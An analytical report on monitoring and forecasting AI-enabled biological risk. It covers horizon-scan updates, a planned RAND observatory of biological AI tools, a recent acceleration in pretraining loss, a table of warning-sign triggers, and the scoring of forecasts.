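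*AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (Teran, 2026), published in March 2026, draws on interviews and other exchanges with 21 experts in late 2025. The experts disagreed about some basic questions. Some considered AI models of DNA revolutionary, but others found them underwhelming. Some thought scientists already had enough data and needed only a smarter model, while others thought the data too messy and incomplete.

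The spring scan followed in May and allows an early check on the winter predictions.

| Winter prediction for the next 6 to 18 months | Situation in spring |
|---|---|
| Agents will work much better with biological tools | Coding agents improved, but some experts saw a pause in connecting language models to outside tools |
| A second wave of protein and genome models will be more accurate | Models improved steadily but still struggled with cases unlike their training data |
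| Laboratories will need far fewer people | Cloud laboratories could still automate only specific workflows |

The long-term outlook also changed. In winter, the main prediction for the next two to five years was that language models would run biological projects as well as human experts. In spring, Teran instead singled out systems that design molecules, test them and retrain themselves on the results in a continuous loop. Such systems might remove the need for laboratory skill.

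Good data were also still scarce in spring, and companies increasingly kept the best data to themselves. Withholding data limits advanced abilities to fewer groups but also makes those abilities harder for an outside analyst to see.

#### Is six months fast enough?

The spring scan covered events up to 1 April. By 23 April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 and a model for the life sciences. Teran added a section about these models under the heading "step-changes", although the main text described a period of steady refinement.

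OpenAI was releasing a new GPT-5 model roughly every six weeks, so about four would come out between scans. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of about four months in 2026, so a new ability could appear in a closed model just after one scan and be downloadable before the next. Specialised tools can spread almost as fast. An open-source rival to AlphaFold 3 with comparable abilities appeared six months after the original and took only a quarter of the computing power to train.

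Publication adds further delay. The winter scan's interviews were about three months old when it was published. If its replacement had come out six months later, the interviews would have been about nine months old by then.

Reviewing the stack every six months is probably often enough for laboratory equipment, datasets and practical skill, but not for general-purpose models. A sensible compromise is to keep that schedule for the whole stack and also update the model layer after any major release. The April addendum was roughly this kind of update, but a fixed rule would make such updates more reliable.

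### RAND's planned observatory

RAND wants to monitor biological AI tools continuously instead of repeating the Global Risk Index from scratch. Its planned Risk Index Observatory would work in four steps:

1. Software searches the web for new tools.
2. A specialised language model reads their technical descriptions and picks out those that may be risky.
3. Experts assess the selected tools.
4. A public website shows summaries, while trusted governments get the details.

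RAND also plans a calculator that would let developers estimate the risk of their own tools and find suitable safeguards.

The second step is likely to cause the most false alarms. A paper on vaccine design uses much the same vocabulary as a paper on a dangerous tool, and developers tend to exaggerate what their tools can do. The software could also count one tool three times if it finds the tool's preprint, journal article and code repository.

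Suppose 1,000 new tools appear in a year, of which ten deserve serious concern. If the software flags 90 per cent of those ten and 5 per cent of the rest, the experts will receive about 59 tools, a manageable number, including nine of the worrying ones. The tenth will be among the roughly 940 tools the software doesn't flag, and a random check of 100 of those would have only about a one in ten chance of finding it.

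RAND could estimate the miss rate with less work by testing the software on the 13 tools that experts have already rated Red. If it flagged only nine, RAND would know that the filter was too weak. The test would be fair only if the language model had not learned from those ratings.

The web search would miss some things before the filter is applied. It cannot find a drug company's private tools, and it may miss a new use for an old tool or a combination of two harmless tools. Analysts would still need interviews to find these.

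Restricting the details is sensible for the same reason that the Index did not name its tools, but it means few outsiders can correct mistakes. RAND could partly make up for this by telling each developer how it rated their tool and letting them respond.

### When a trend breaks

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, shows how quickly a well-established trend can change. Its data concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. "Loss" measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen before. On OpenAI's own code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving major open problems in mathematics.

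*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the 13 published models for METR and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, had suggested a slowdown.

OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. On the 2022–2025 trend, the loss would take 2.7 years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 (0.06 ÷ 0.022). At the new rate, it would take less than five months (0.06 ÷ 0.156). An analyst who relied on the old trend would therefore predict these abilities more than two years too late, even though that trend fitted more than three years of data well.

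It is less clear whether the new rate will last. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and only in small part to automation, although AI has helped design its newest models. In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) similarly suggests that two years of delayed research produced results all at once, just as OpenAI had computing power to spare. If so, progress should slow again once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI is instead doing more and more of the research, progress could continue at this pace or get faster.

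The measurements also have weaknesses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi mentions concerns that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens and that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though he doubts the second. Microsoft has since reported a loss of 0.819 for one of its models on the same test, so at least one other developer has reached a similar level.

A change at one company can look like a change across the whole field. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that when the pace of progress in general capability roughly doubled in 2024, the change came from OpenAI, which was then in the lead. Anthropic's models sped up similarly only in late 2025. Analysts should therefore plot each developer separately before concluding that the frontier has sped up twice.

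Loss also misses improvements from later training. Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve in December and stressed that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models:

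| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A warning sign set at a loss of 0.88 would have flagged GPT-4.5 but missed o3, the most capable of the three. Training compute has a similar problem. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the compute thresholds in President Biden's order and China's draft list would not have caught them.

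For now, it makes sense to keep two projections, one at the old rate and one at the new, and to give each a probability. The analyst can then run both through the dependency graph. The difference between them may not matter if the actor's bottleneck is laboratory work.

### Choosing warning signs

Experts told Teran that the field had produced many evaluations without first deciding how much risk is acceptable, so nobody knows what to do about the results. A warning sign avoids this problem if analysts choose the trigger and the response before they see the data.

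The nine indicators that LaLonde and colleagues proposed in 2024 are a useful starting point but need updating. Three have happened at least once. Developers have connected language models to biological tools, combined AI with laboratory robots, and opened cloud laboratories to customers. The question now is how well these systems work and how much human help they need. Only two of the nine indicators include a number, and one of those, protein tools that are more than 90 per cent accurate, doesn't specify a test.

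The table below updates the list. Its triggers are illustrative, and an analyst would adjust them to the actor and harm in question.

| Layer | Observable | Source | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Results for a given amount of training compute | Developers and independent testers | Two results in a row fall outside the forecast range | Revise the trend |
| General-purpose models | Open release | Model-sharing sites and private tests | An open-weight model matches one that its developer restricts | Stop counting that developer's safeguards as a defence |
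| AI agents | Human help per completed task | Test records | Help falls by half on harmless tasks | Commission a new trial with human participants |
| Biological AI tools | Independent replication | Papers from unconnected laboratories | Two laboratories confirm a new ability | Ask experts to reassess the tool |
| Data | Public access | Data repositories | A large new set of measurements appears | Ask what a model could learn from it |
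| DNA synthesis | Benchtop machines in use | Makers' sales and laboratory surveys | The number doubles in a year | Re-estimate how much DNA outside companies check |
| Laboratory services | Price of a standard experiment | Published quotes | The price halves in a year | Review who can afford it and how operators vet customers |
| Practical skill | Staff hours per 100 routine experiments | Laboratory operators | Hours fall by 90 per cent | Treat this skill as something an actor can buy |

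Most of these signs should lead to a review rather than an immediate change in the threat level. A price might halve because one company is offering a discount, and a new model might do well on a test because the questions were in its training data. Combinations of signs matter more, because cheaper laboratory services and AI agents that need less help could together remove an obstacle that neither would remove alone.

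Lowering a trigger gives more time to respond but causes more false alarms. Low triggers therefore suit actions that take little effort, such as a second test, while a more burdensome action, such as a new regulation, needs stronger evidence. If a laboratory stops publishing its prices or a developer keeps its best models internal, analysts should record "unknown" rather than "no change".

### Scoring forecasts and redrawing the layers

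Many forecasts are too vague to score. Almost any improvement could satisfy the winter scan's forecast of "much better automated labs". Analysts can score a forecast that gives an event, a date, a probability and a source that will show whether the event happened. An example is "There is a 30 per cent chance that by the end of 2027 a commercial laboratory will report 100 enzyme tests in a row without human help."

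Analysts can then calculate the Brier score, which is the average of:

(probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Suppose an analyst gives five events an 80 per cent chance each, and four of them happen. The score is (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) ÷ 5 = 0.16. Someone who answered 50 per cent every time would score 0.25.

For quantities such as prices, analysts can check how often the result falls within the forecast range. About nine in ten results should fall within 90 per cent ranges. If only five in ten do, the ranges are too narrow. For warning signs, analysts can count the false alarms and the missed changes, and record how much notice each correct alarm gave.

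Forecasters should score every forecast, including those that prove wrong. *What happened next* (Frontiers, 2026) reviews the World Economic Forum's earlier lists but picks out successes. One is AI for scientific discovery, which was on the 2024 list. A Nobel Prize that October was awarded partly for AlphaFold, but AlphaFold 2 had made its breakthrough in 2020, so the listing was more recognition of an existing advance than a prediction.

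Scores should also be separate for each layer, because experts can forecast too low for one and too high for another. Forecasters expected far more beginners to succeed in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues than did. But according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 1.9. Raising every forecast would have made Greenblatt's more accurate and the laboratory forecast less accurate.

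Repeated errors in one layer may mean that the analyst has drawn it badly. If two parts of a layer change at different speeds, the analyst should probably split it. Comparing GPT-4o with o3 gives a good reason to track pretraining and later training separately. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning, which a single "training" layer would hide.

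Layers can also merge. OpenAI's life-science model connects to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. If customers could get the model and the tools only as one package, a map of those customers' capabilities could show both as a single layer. A map of a university that runs the same tools on its own computers would still need separate layers. After redrawing a layer, analysts should keep the old version for one more cycle to tell changes in the technology from changes in the map.
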